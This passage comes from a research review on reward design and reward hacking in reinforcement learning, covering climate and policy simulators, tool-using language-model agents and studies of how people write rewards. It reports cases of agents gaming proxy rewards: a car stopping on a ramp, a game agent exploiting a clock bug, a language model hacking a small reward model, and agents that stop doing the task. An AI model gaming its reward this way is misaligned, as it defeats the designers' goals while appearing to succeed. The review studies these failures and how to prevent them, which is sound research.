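In other words, switching from π′ to π looks like progress on the proxy and is a step backwards in reality.

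Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

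That safety disappears if the robot's policy can involve chance. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, it averages 0.5 on both, so its proxy reward rises while its true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when policies may involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

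Almost every reward anyone would write for a policy simulator is therefore hackable. A reward counts as hackable if switching between some pair of policies would raise it while lowering the true reward, even if training would never make that switch. So the definition can't explain why four of the nine proxies in Pan and colleagues' study did no harm as the networks grew.

### Why a proxy first helps and then hurts

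Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path that training takes. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later years discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which the return rises.

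A small invented example shows the mechanism. Each year a government does nothing, taxes carbon or subsidises renewables. In truth a year of tax is worth 3 points, a year of subsidy 2 and an idle year 0. The proxy has the two measures the wrong way round, with 2 for the tax and 3 for the subsidy. Always taxing earns 3 in truth and 2 on the proxy, and always subsidising earns 2 and 3, so the pair is hackable. The agent begins by choosing at random and changes its frequencies in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

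| Point in training | Idle | Tax | Subsidy | Proxy reward per year | True reward per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Idle years run out | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Best policy on the proxy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first the agent replaces idle years, which raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once no idle years are left, it has reached a face of the solid and can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing tax with subsidy. Each such change lowers the true reward. The proxy was wrong by the same amount from the start, but the error did no visible damage while the agent still had idle years to replace.

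Whether reaching a face starts a decline depends on the angle between the two rewards, which is 38 degrees here, and on the angle at which the proxy's direction meets the face. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy reward gained per unit of change never increases from one stretch of the path to the next, and they argue that this makes a decline more likely the longer training continues.

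The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 tested combinations of small random environments and rewards. The true rewards and proxies were drawn at random, so this rate doesn't predict how often the same thing would happen with rewards that people design. The drops were slightly larger for agents with a higher γ, but the correlation was only 0.07, too weak to support a warning about long horizons.

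From this geometry, a designer who can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can also tell when to stop training, which is as soon as some reward within that angle might start to fall. In the example, a limit of 38 degrees means that training stops when the idle years run out, with a true reward of 2.4. This avoids the fall to 2, but the agent also misses the 3 points from always taxing, which it would never find by training on this proxy. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment.

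In a comment on the paper's blog version, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2ε. The damage comes when a proxy fits well in familiar conditions but fails completely elsewhere, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. A reply from the paper's side conceded much of this, noting that the angle treats all states and actions alike, whereas two rewards usually seem close because they agree in the few situations people have seen.

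### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. Average speed qualifies as a proxy because faster cars mean shorter commutes in normal traffic. The correlation no longer holds when a car parks on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

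This leads to a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for spending its time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the frequencies of states and actions have moved. For each situation, χ² adds the squared change in frequency divided by the old frequency. Suppose an agent raises the share of days spent in lockdown with empty hospitals by 19 percentage points. If the reference share was 1%, √χ² is 1.91, but if it was 20%, √χ² is only 0.47. The same change costs four times as much when the behaviour used to be rare.

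They proved that if a policy has a higher value of this penalised return than the reference policy, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. A designer still has to guess r, because it depends on the unknown true reward.

They tested the penalty in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written government responses to COVID-19, and an existing insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The last row gives the penalised agent's improvement over the reference policy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

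| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best χ² penalty | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| Share of gap closed | 84% | 16% | 86% |

The penalty prevented a collapse in all three, but in the epidemic it achieved little more than that. The proxy omits political cost, and the agent can't learn how to reduce that cost by staying close to what past governments did. The agent trained on the true reward may also have taken actions that past governments rarely took, and the penalty discourages such actions.

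Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the best true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one left the true reward at −54. In the glucose simulator, a penalty five times as strong as the best one gave −113, worse than the reference policy. An exact solution of the formula could not do worse than the reference policy, so the approximations used in training probably failed.

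Penalising differences from the reference policy's individual actions, as developers usually do when training language models, did not improve on that policy in the epidemic or glucose simulators. Giving slightly less insulin at each dose changes each action only a little but can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A carbon price slightly below the reference every year could likewise lead to a much warmer world, so for long episodes it makes more sense to penalise unfamiliar states.

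This method is hard to apply to climate policy, however, because its guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes visits, and no government has yet completed a transition to carbon-free growth. In the AYS model, the penalty for going to the green fixed point would be infinite if the reference policy never reached it. The method would therefore work against a designer who thinks the present course is unacceptable, because it is suited to improving on an acceptable policy.

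### Later work on the same simulators

Researchers have since tried to correct the proxy, plan for its errors or write a better one at the outset. Because an unhackable reward is nearly impossible to achieve, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a weaker guarantee. It proves that its repaired reward is unhackable when comparing only the best policy under that reward with a reference policy. This rules out a trained agent that looks better than the reference but is actually worse, though it leaves open how much better a third policy might be.

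*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a max-min method, which looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance. Its test environments include the traffic and epidemic simulators. In the epidemic simulator, the true reward balances infections, political disruption and the smoothness of policy over time.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) starts from written descriptions of what the reward should contain in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. It distinguishes realistic descriptions, which a stakeholder could reasonably give, from privileged ones, which are probably more specific than any stakeholder could give. Omitting political cost is a failure when writing the description. A penalty or a worst-case method can limit the damage from a missing cost, but someone still has to say that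 the cost matters.

The episodes in these simulators are short compared with the timescales of climate policy. Kompella and colleagues' simulated epidemic lasts 120 days, and Pan and colleagues ran the traffic simulator for 270 steps. It is an open question how the same faults would develop over eighty simulated years.

### Exploits under an end-state reward

An end-state reward would remove some of these failures. If the traffic agent earned 1 point when every car had reached its destination by the end of the run, and 0 otherwise, stopping on the ramp would earn nothing. The bicycle that rode in circles and the AYS agents that delayed their arrival also collected rewards along the way, which they wouldn't receive under an end-state reward.

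Neither Pan and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues tested an end-state reward in the traffic, epidemic or glucose simulators, so its advantage there has been argued for but not shown. An experiment would need to account for how much each agent had learned. In Pan and colleagues' study, weaker agents often earned more true reward because they had not found the exploit, so an agent with an end-state reward might look safer only because it had learned less.

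The goal set can also be a bad proxy. Suppose the epidemic agent earns 1 point if, on day 120, the hospital is below capacity and there are no restrictions. A government that does nothing might well earn the point, because an unrestricted epidemic can run out of people to infect by day 120, and deaths before then don't affect the reward. Political cost would be missing from this reward too.

The formal definition of hacking also covers rewards with sharp thresholds. Skalse and colleagues show that a step function is hackable as a stand-in for a smooth, bell-shaped reward, even though it looks like a harmless simplification. In the near miss described earlier, an agent rewarded only for ending at or below 2°C would choose a coin toss between 1.9°C and 4°C over a certain 2.01°C, although the coin toss does more harm on average.

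Laidlaw and colleagues documented hacking of a reward that arrives only at the end, though in a language model. They trained it on scores from a small reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. Each response gets a single score once it is complete, so if each word counts as a step, this is a graded end-state reward. Without a penalty, the average score from a larger reward model, which served as the true reward, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best χ² penalty, it rose to 16.9. The researchers didn't train on the larger model's scores because they found that an agent could hack those as well. Giving the reward only at the end did not prevent hacking, because the error was in how the small model scored the finished response.

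Simulator errors are a separate danger. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that let an agent bypass the task, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. In Riverraid, some of Pan and colleagues' agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock kept running. Their reward was for surviving as long as possible with little shooting, so they scored highly without flying anywhere. A single point for being alive at the end would also have rewarded this behavior.

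That reward arrived throughout the game, so the case is only indirect evidence about end-state rewards. But a policy simulator can have similar faults. If its temperature readings had an error as large as GCAM-Gym's, a world at 4°C in the final year could pass a 2°C target.

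## Sparse and dense rewards compared on language-model and robot tasks

Few experiments in policy simulators compare rewards while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have run more of these comparisons on other long tasks, such as planning a trip, doing chores in a simulated home or moving objects with a robot arm. Most of the agents in these comparisons are language models that call tools or give commands to a robot, and most had learned something about the task before reinforcement learning began.

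### Scoring an itinerary

In the TravelPlanner test, a language model plans a trip by searching a database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. One request is for a five-day trip for two people from Lake Charles to two cities in Texas, with a budget of $4,600 and accommodation that allows parties. A program checks the finished itinerary against eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the traveller's requirements, in this case the budget and the party rule.

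Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four rewards:

- SUCCESS is 1 if the itinerary passes every check and 0 otherwise.
- MACRO gives one point for passing all the commonsense rules, one for meeting all the traveller's requirements, and one for doing both.
- SUM adds to MACRO the share of rules passed and the share of requirements met.
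- CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the training requests, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

Three possible itineraries for the Texas trip would score as follows:

| Itinerary | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a restaurant and exceeds the budget | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats a restaurant | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Passes every check | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The agent receives SUM only once, when the itinerary is complete, although Wu and colleagues call it dense. By the definitions used so far, all four rewards are end-state rewards, and they differ in how much credit they give to a near miss. The experiment is therefore relevant to choosing between a 0/1 reward and a graded one for the final year, but it doesn't test yearly rewards.

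### Results by model size

Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each size, they changed only the reward and kept the same starting model, 1,000 training requests, learning algorithm and settings. All the models had first learned to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a much larger model. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new travel requests that each agent fulfilled, followed by its average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which it answered by searching Wikipedia.

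| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

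On travel requests, the curriculum did best for the two smaller models and SUM did best for the largest. Because SUCCESS never came first, Wu and colleagues conclude that a pure success reward is suboptimal, but this is weak evidence. If all four rewards were equally good, each would still have a 42% chance of missing first place at all three model sizes. SUCCESS was also within 3.3 points of the best reward at every size, and the results have no error bars for variation between training runs.

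The difficulty of the training requests and the choice of algorithm mattered more than the reward. With the curriculum reward, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.9% of the test requests after training only on hard requests and 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. At the smallest model size, an algorithm that explores more raised the result with MACRO from 30.1% to 37.5%, higher than any of the four rewards achieved with the standard algorithm.

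The factual questions test whether the training helps or harms the agent on tasks other than travel planning. Compared with imitation alone, the largest model scored 5.2 points lower with SUM and 1.0 point higher with MACRO. Wu and colleagues say overly dense rewards made the model too specialised in travel planning. But the largest model also lost 3.2 points with SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, and the smallest model did better with SUM than with SUCCESS, so reward density can't be the whole explanation.

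### Why the starting success rate matters

The idea of the curriculum came from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025). In *Planner-R1*, they tested very similar rewards on the same task and found much larger differences between them with the smaller of two models. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, without the imitation stage, and repeated each experiment five times. The smaller model fulfilled 39.9% of requests with the fully graded reward, 27.1% with the curriculum and none in any of the five runs with the success reward. The larger model fulfilled between 42% and 47% with every reward, and the differences were not statistically significant.

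The learning algorithm in both studies, GRPO, helps explain the contrast. The agent makes eight attempts at the same request, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail under a 0/1 reward, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing from them. If all requests are equally hard, an agent that succeeds 6.9% of the time, like Wu and colleagues' smallest model after imitation, will have at least one success in about 44% of its groups. At a success rate of 0.6%, where Zhu and colleagues' larger model started, the figure is about 5%. Their smaller model started at zero, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce.

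Even a coarsely graded reward can fix this. In experiments from *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), agents trained on a binary reward ended up slightly worse than before training, while those trained on a graded reward improved. Rounding the grades to 0, 0.5 or 1 preserved 96% of the advantage. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on software repair tasks, rewarding the agent only for passing every test raised its success rate from 4% to just 4.2%, while rewarding it for the share of tests passed resulted in a 22% success rate.

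Partial credit can also change the goal. Zhu and colleagues argue that all their rewards have the same best policy, because an itinerary that passes every check gets the top score on each. This is true as long as such an itinerary is always within reach, and TravelPlanner's requests are designed so that at least one exists. In a simulator with random shocks, there may be no public policy that is certain to succeed. Suppose one policy always produces the 2.875-point near miss, while another has an even chance of scoring 5 or 0. The first scores higher under SUM, since the second averages 2.5, but the second scores higher under SUCCESS because a near miss earns nothing.

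A curriculum that ends with SUCCESS restores the original goal, but may do so too late. If the agent has already settled on the near miss, it will score 0 on every attempt in the final stage and get no signal to learn from. *RSPO* (2026) describes an alternative in which dense rewards guide some of the exploration, but the final policy learns from the resulting attempts using only the task's own reward.

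### Subgoals in longer tasks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, did give rewards along the way. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text on two kinds of simulated robot task. In EB-ALFRED, it plans household chores by choosing actions such as "find a HandTowel". In EB-Manipulation, it controls the movements of a robot arm directly. Chen and colleagues compared a reward for success alone with one that had two additions:

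- A subgoal reward, given the first time the agent meets one of the conditions for completing a chore, or brings the arm close to the right object.
- A behaviour reward, which penalises impossible actions in the chores, such as picking up an object with a full hand. In the arm tasks, it depends on how accurately the agent describes what it sees.

The agent can earn each subgoal reward only once, so it can't go back and forth to collect the same reward repeatedly, as the bicycle agent did. With all other settings the same, the additions raised the success rate from 46% to 60% on unfamiliar chores, but by only 2.1 percentage points on unfamiliar arm tasks. Either addition alone helped only a little.

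Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the chores taking more steps. But the two sets of tasks also require different skills and use different subgoals, so length may not be the only cause. The scores are consistent with about 100 unfamiliar tasks of each kind, which would make the gains about 14 tasks and 2 tasks. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) offers a closer comparison because all its tasks involve answering questions by searching. Removing the rewards for individual turns lowered scores by about 4 points on questions that need one piece of information and about 15 points on questions that need several.

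The chore experiments also show the limits of a denser reward. The model scored 0 on every task when it had no training before reinforcement learning. Changing how the algorithm estimated the value of each turn raised success on unfamiliar chores by 12 points, nearly as much as the extra rewards did.

### Guidance in place of a denser reward

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and give the agent hints about how to act. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) took these hints from OpenVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran two tests, both using PPO as the learning algorithm.

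In the first, they made four standard tasks ten times longer. PPO alone had a 0% success rate within the training budget, while PPO with occasional hints throughout training reached 40.3%. The standard versions of these tasks have dense rewards, so PPO's failure suggests that frequent rewards may not be enough when an episode is very long.

The second test used simplified rewards, such as a reward only for picking up the object. The agent learned to move in roughly the direction that OpenVLA suggested but chose how far to move, and the suggestions stopped once its rewards were clearly rising. The average success rate was 78.1%, compared with 34.2% for PPO alone. When the agent also had to copy the size of each movement, the rate was only 35.3%.

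Part of that gap comes from when Moroncelli and colleagues measured success. On one task, PPO scored 0% at the chosen cut-off but averaged about 60% over all of training. Across all tasks and all of training, success averaged 78.4% with hints and 61.8% without. Weak guides helped in the second test, so the researchers suggest that the guide's quality isn't critical, but in the first test a weaker version of OpenVLA raised success to only 8.3%.

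Neither test included a denser reward as an alternative, so the results don't show which remedy is better. For public policy, hints have the advantage of adding nothing to the goal. The schedule from a conventional DICE solver could guide a simulated government on when to raise the carbon price, leaving the amount to the agent. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Intermediate rewards that mislead

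Frequent rewards can also hurt performance. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained an agent to handle airline customers' requests. The agent succeeded in 58% of test conversations before training and 68% after training with a reward only for the correct final result. It succeeded in just 54% after training with extra rewards for each turn, which the researchers had set by intuition. However, the two training runs also used different learning rates, and the researchers attribute 70% of the gap between them to that difference.

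They did find a fault in the rewards, though: the agent earned 0.3 for looking up information, but look-ups were equally common in successful and failed conversations. When they set each reward by how strongly that kind of step correlated with success, the agent reached 69.5%, only slightly better than with the final reward alone. A climate modeller could make the same check by running many simulations and seeing whether, for example, renewable knowledge in year 20 predicts carbon-free growth in year 80. This requires some successful runs, and a good predictor of success may still not cause it.

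*Tev* (2026) reproduces the stalling seen in the AYS model. Rewarding progress raised the success rate by 4 points over a final reward alone. But when the agent received its current progress score as a reward at every step, its attempts were longer and it more often ran out of room before submitting its work.

GRPO can magnify a small bonus because it divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. If all eight attempts in a group fail but half of them earn a bonus of 0.01, the scaled difference is as large as if half had succeeded and half had failed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received an extra reward for predicting what would happen next. Because of this scaling, they learned to make their surroundings predictable and stopped doing the task.

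### From travel plans to public policy

Learning from sparse rewards is probably harder for a simulated government that starts by acting at random than the results for pretrained agents suggest. In the AYS model, PPO almost never succeeded with the sparse reward. A modeller could make learning easier by first training the agent to imitate a solver's schedules, or by including easier starting conditions, much as Wu and colleagues mixed easy requests with hard ones.

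*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that doubling the number of intermediate rewards per attempt while halving the number of attempts led to about the same performance. So for a simulator as fast as the AYS model, it may be simpler to run more episodes than to design more rewards. Running more episodes doesn't help with a 0/1 reward that no attempt ever earns, and it is less attractive in a large model such as GCAM.

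Checking success is the hardest part to carry over to policy problems. In travel planning, a program can check whether a hotel allows parties, and the traveller has already decided that this matters. A program can also check whether warming in a simulated world stays below 2°C, but the result is only as reliable as the climate model. In the software experiments, replacing the real tests with ones written by GPT-4.1 cut the success rate from 22% to 9.3%, even though the agent still received partial credit.

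People also disagree about which conditions a good end state should meet, and which to give up if they can't all be met. SUM weights its five parts equally, which matters little when a perfect itinerary is available. If no public policy can meet the targets for warming, income and inequality together, the weights in the reward determine which target the agent gives up.

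## Studies of how people choose and check rewards

Most people choose the weights in a reward by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers tested how well this method works in a small game with a known measure of success.

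### A small game that experts got wrong

In the game, called Hungry Thirsty, the agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The success measure can itself serve as the reward, with 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for the rest.

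Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward that works with one set of training settings also works with another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed γ or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones). With one reward, agents averaged about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

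Rankings of 107 rewards also changed when the researchers switched between four learning algorithms. Some of this may be noise, because each ranking used only ten training runs per reward, and rewards of similar quality would swap places even with the same algorithm. With one reward, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger using DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 steps using A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but had roughly halved, as one would expect when retesting the most extreme case. PPO and A2C were the only two algorithms that did best with the same reward, which was the measure of success itself.

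A modeller who keeps adjusting a climate reward until PPO learns well from it may end up with a reward that suits PPO in particular. Wolf's AYS comparison had the reverse problem because the algorithms' settings had been tuned to one of the rewards.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. Afterwards the researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward, so that bad results couldn't be due to poor training. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right policy. Only 47% did so in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners, even though the task can be described in one sentence.

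The usual cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they reasoned was best, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 repeatedly, while going to the food could mean a long walk back at −1 a step. Most participants (83%) scored situations this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up. The same mistake is easy to make with a yearly climate reward, because a score that seems fair for one year may be far too high if the agent can collect it eighty times.

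Almost all the participants (97%) added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the measure of success alone. Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted their rewards. This figure is less reliable because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier attempt beat the final reward with any one of three standard algorithms, by a margin of 2% of the steps in training. With several attempts and three algorithms, that could happen fairly often by chance.

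They advise defining two separate rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes instead treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and having the agent act cautiously in new ones. The rewards that worked only in the easy layouts are a good reason to do this.

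### An audit of driving rewards

Published rewards have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, 10 of them in depth. They developed eight checks for rewards, and these apply equally well to policy simulators. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

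| Check | Invented example in a climate simulator |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for each wind farm, whatever happens to emissions |
| A ranking that people reject | A higher return for economic collapse than for a stable economy |
| The wrong tolerance of risk | A return that favours gambling on collapse for slightly faster growth |
| A loophole the agent can learn | A bonus for each tonne of carbon captured, even if the agent emitted it on purpose |
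| A missing outcome | No term for unemployment |
| An outcome counted twice | Flood damage subtracted from output and then penalised again |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the carbon price looks sensible |
| An incomplete description | A published reward with no discount factor |

At least 13 of the 19 driving rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Both discourage swerving, even when the driver needs to swerve to avoid a pedestrian. Eight of the papers studied in depth used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping terms from the real goal.

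For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily this happens. If a car earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for crashing, a car that crashes after four stretches ends with 3 points, while a parked car has 0.

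A reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still tolerate far too much risk. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have equal value when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. An agent with this reward would rather drive than stay parked as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point, and they converted it to kilometres per collision for each of the nine rewards. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety isn't a fair standard.)

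A large crash penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move, so a designer might defend a small one. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can have this effect, but they would start with a better policy or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. How much risk is acceptable shouldn't depend on how badly the agent currently drives.

### The same test for a climate reward

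Take an invented 80-year simulation in which the yearly reward is

income per person − w × degrees of warming above 1.5°C

with today's income set to 1. The alternative end-state reward is 1 if the final year has at most 2°C of warming and at least today's income, and 0 otherwise. Nothing is discounted.

In the steady path, income stays at 1 and warming at 1.5°C. In the collapse path, income is 1.5 for 60 years while warming averages 2.5°C, and then income falls to 0.1 for 20 years at 4.5°C. Hardly anyone would choose the collapse. Its yearly rewards add up to

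60 × (1.5 − w) + 20 × (0.1 − 3w) = 92 − 120w

while the steady path earns 80. The yearly reward therefore ranks the two correctly only if w is above 0.1. A designer who had picked 0.05 would learn from this one comparison, without training any agent, that the weight is too low.

| Path | Yearly reward, w = 0.05 | Yearly reward, w = 0.2 | End-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green growth: income 1.5 throughout, 1.5°C | 120 | 120 | 1 |
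| Steady | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Long depression: income 0.4 for 70 years, then 1, at 1.5°C | 38 | 38 | 1 |
| Collapse | 86 | 68 | 0 |

The end-state reward correctly ranks the steady path above the collapse, but it wrongly gives the long depression the same score as green growth. The error comes from a missing condition in the goal set on what happens before the final year, not from an incorrect weight.

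With w = 0.2, the reward ranks every pair of certain outcomes correctly, so the next step is to check how much risk an agent would take. Suppose a government can keep the steady path or gamble on green growth, with collapse if the gamble fails. If p is the chance of success, the two options have equal value when 120p + 68(1 − p) = 80, which gives p ≈ 0.23. An agent with this reward would therefore accept up to about a 77% chance of collapse.

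If people would accept a risk of at most 1%, the warming weight w would have to be about 33, and a tenth of a degree of warming above 1.5°C would then outweigh a year's income. This suggests adding a term for the collapse itself, which the reward lacks, instead of raising w. With w left at 0.2, a one-off penalty of about 3,950 points for collapse would lower the tolerated risk to 1%.

The end-state reward leads to the opposite extreme. Steady and green growth both score 1, so the agent would refuse even a tiny risk of collapse for a 50% higher income. Raising the income required by the goal set to 1.2 would reverse the agent's attitude to risk, because the steady path would then score 0 and the agent would accept any gamble with some chance of green growth.

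Knox and colleagues left out discounting because they regarded it as an aid to training, not part of the driving task. In a policy simulator, it is safer to run the check both with and without discounting. With γ = 0.96, the collapse comes so late and is discounted so much that w has to exceed 0.39 for the steady path to score higher, so the weight of 0.2 would fail the check.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

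Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such comparisons into a score. People say which of two outcomes they prefer for a number of pairs, and the score measures how well the returns agree. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which people and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in people's judgement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score as long as the paths in each pair start from the same conditions.

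In the climate example, suppose people rank green growth above the steady path, and both above the depression and the collapse, but disagree about which of the last two is worse. That leaves five pairs with an agreed order. With w = 0.05, the yearly reward ranks four of them correctly and one incorrectly, for a score of 0.60. The end-state reward ranks two correctly and ties the other three, for a score of 0.63. These scores are close even though the errors differ in kind, so a designer also needs to see which pairs each reward misorders or ties.

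The yearly reward with w = 0.2 gets a perfect score, even though it favors gambles. Muslimani and colleagues let people compare uncertain outcomes as well as certain ones, which would expose this fault. Adding one pair, in which people prefer the steady path to a coin toss between green growth and collapse, lowers the score to 0.67.

Two small experiments suggest that the score helps. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty and picked the better one 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. However, the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the game's own measure of success, so the score was bound to be roughly right.

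In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a person's actual preferences between video clips of a simulated moon landing. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights, six with the score and five without. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time with the score and 20% without. This 43-percentage-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error because results varied so much within each group.

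*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people, mostly with no training in AI, find it easier to specify an end-state goal correctly than a reward. Participants watched a robot or a self-driving car complete a task, then described its aim either as facts that should be true at the end or as points for taking certain actions in certain conditions. In the main test, 18% of the goals and 47% of the rewards were correct. People often listed something that was true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When the videos showed more clearly which facts stopped being true, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct, though only five people took part in that version.

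Participants still found goals easier, and writing rewards took about 1.8 times as long. The tasks involved no chance and no conflict between aims, so the study can't show which format suits a climate target. But the typical mistake could easily carry over to climate targets. Someone who lists "a high carbon tax" among the conditions for 2100 has confused a step toward the end state with the end state itself, since a carbon-free economy might no longer need the tax.

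### Discretion and arbitrary rewards

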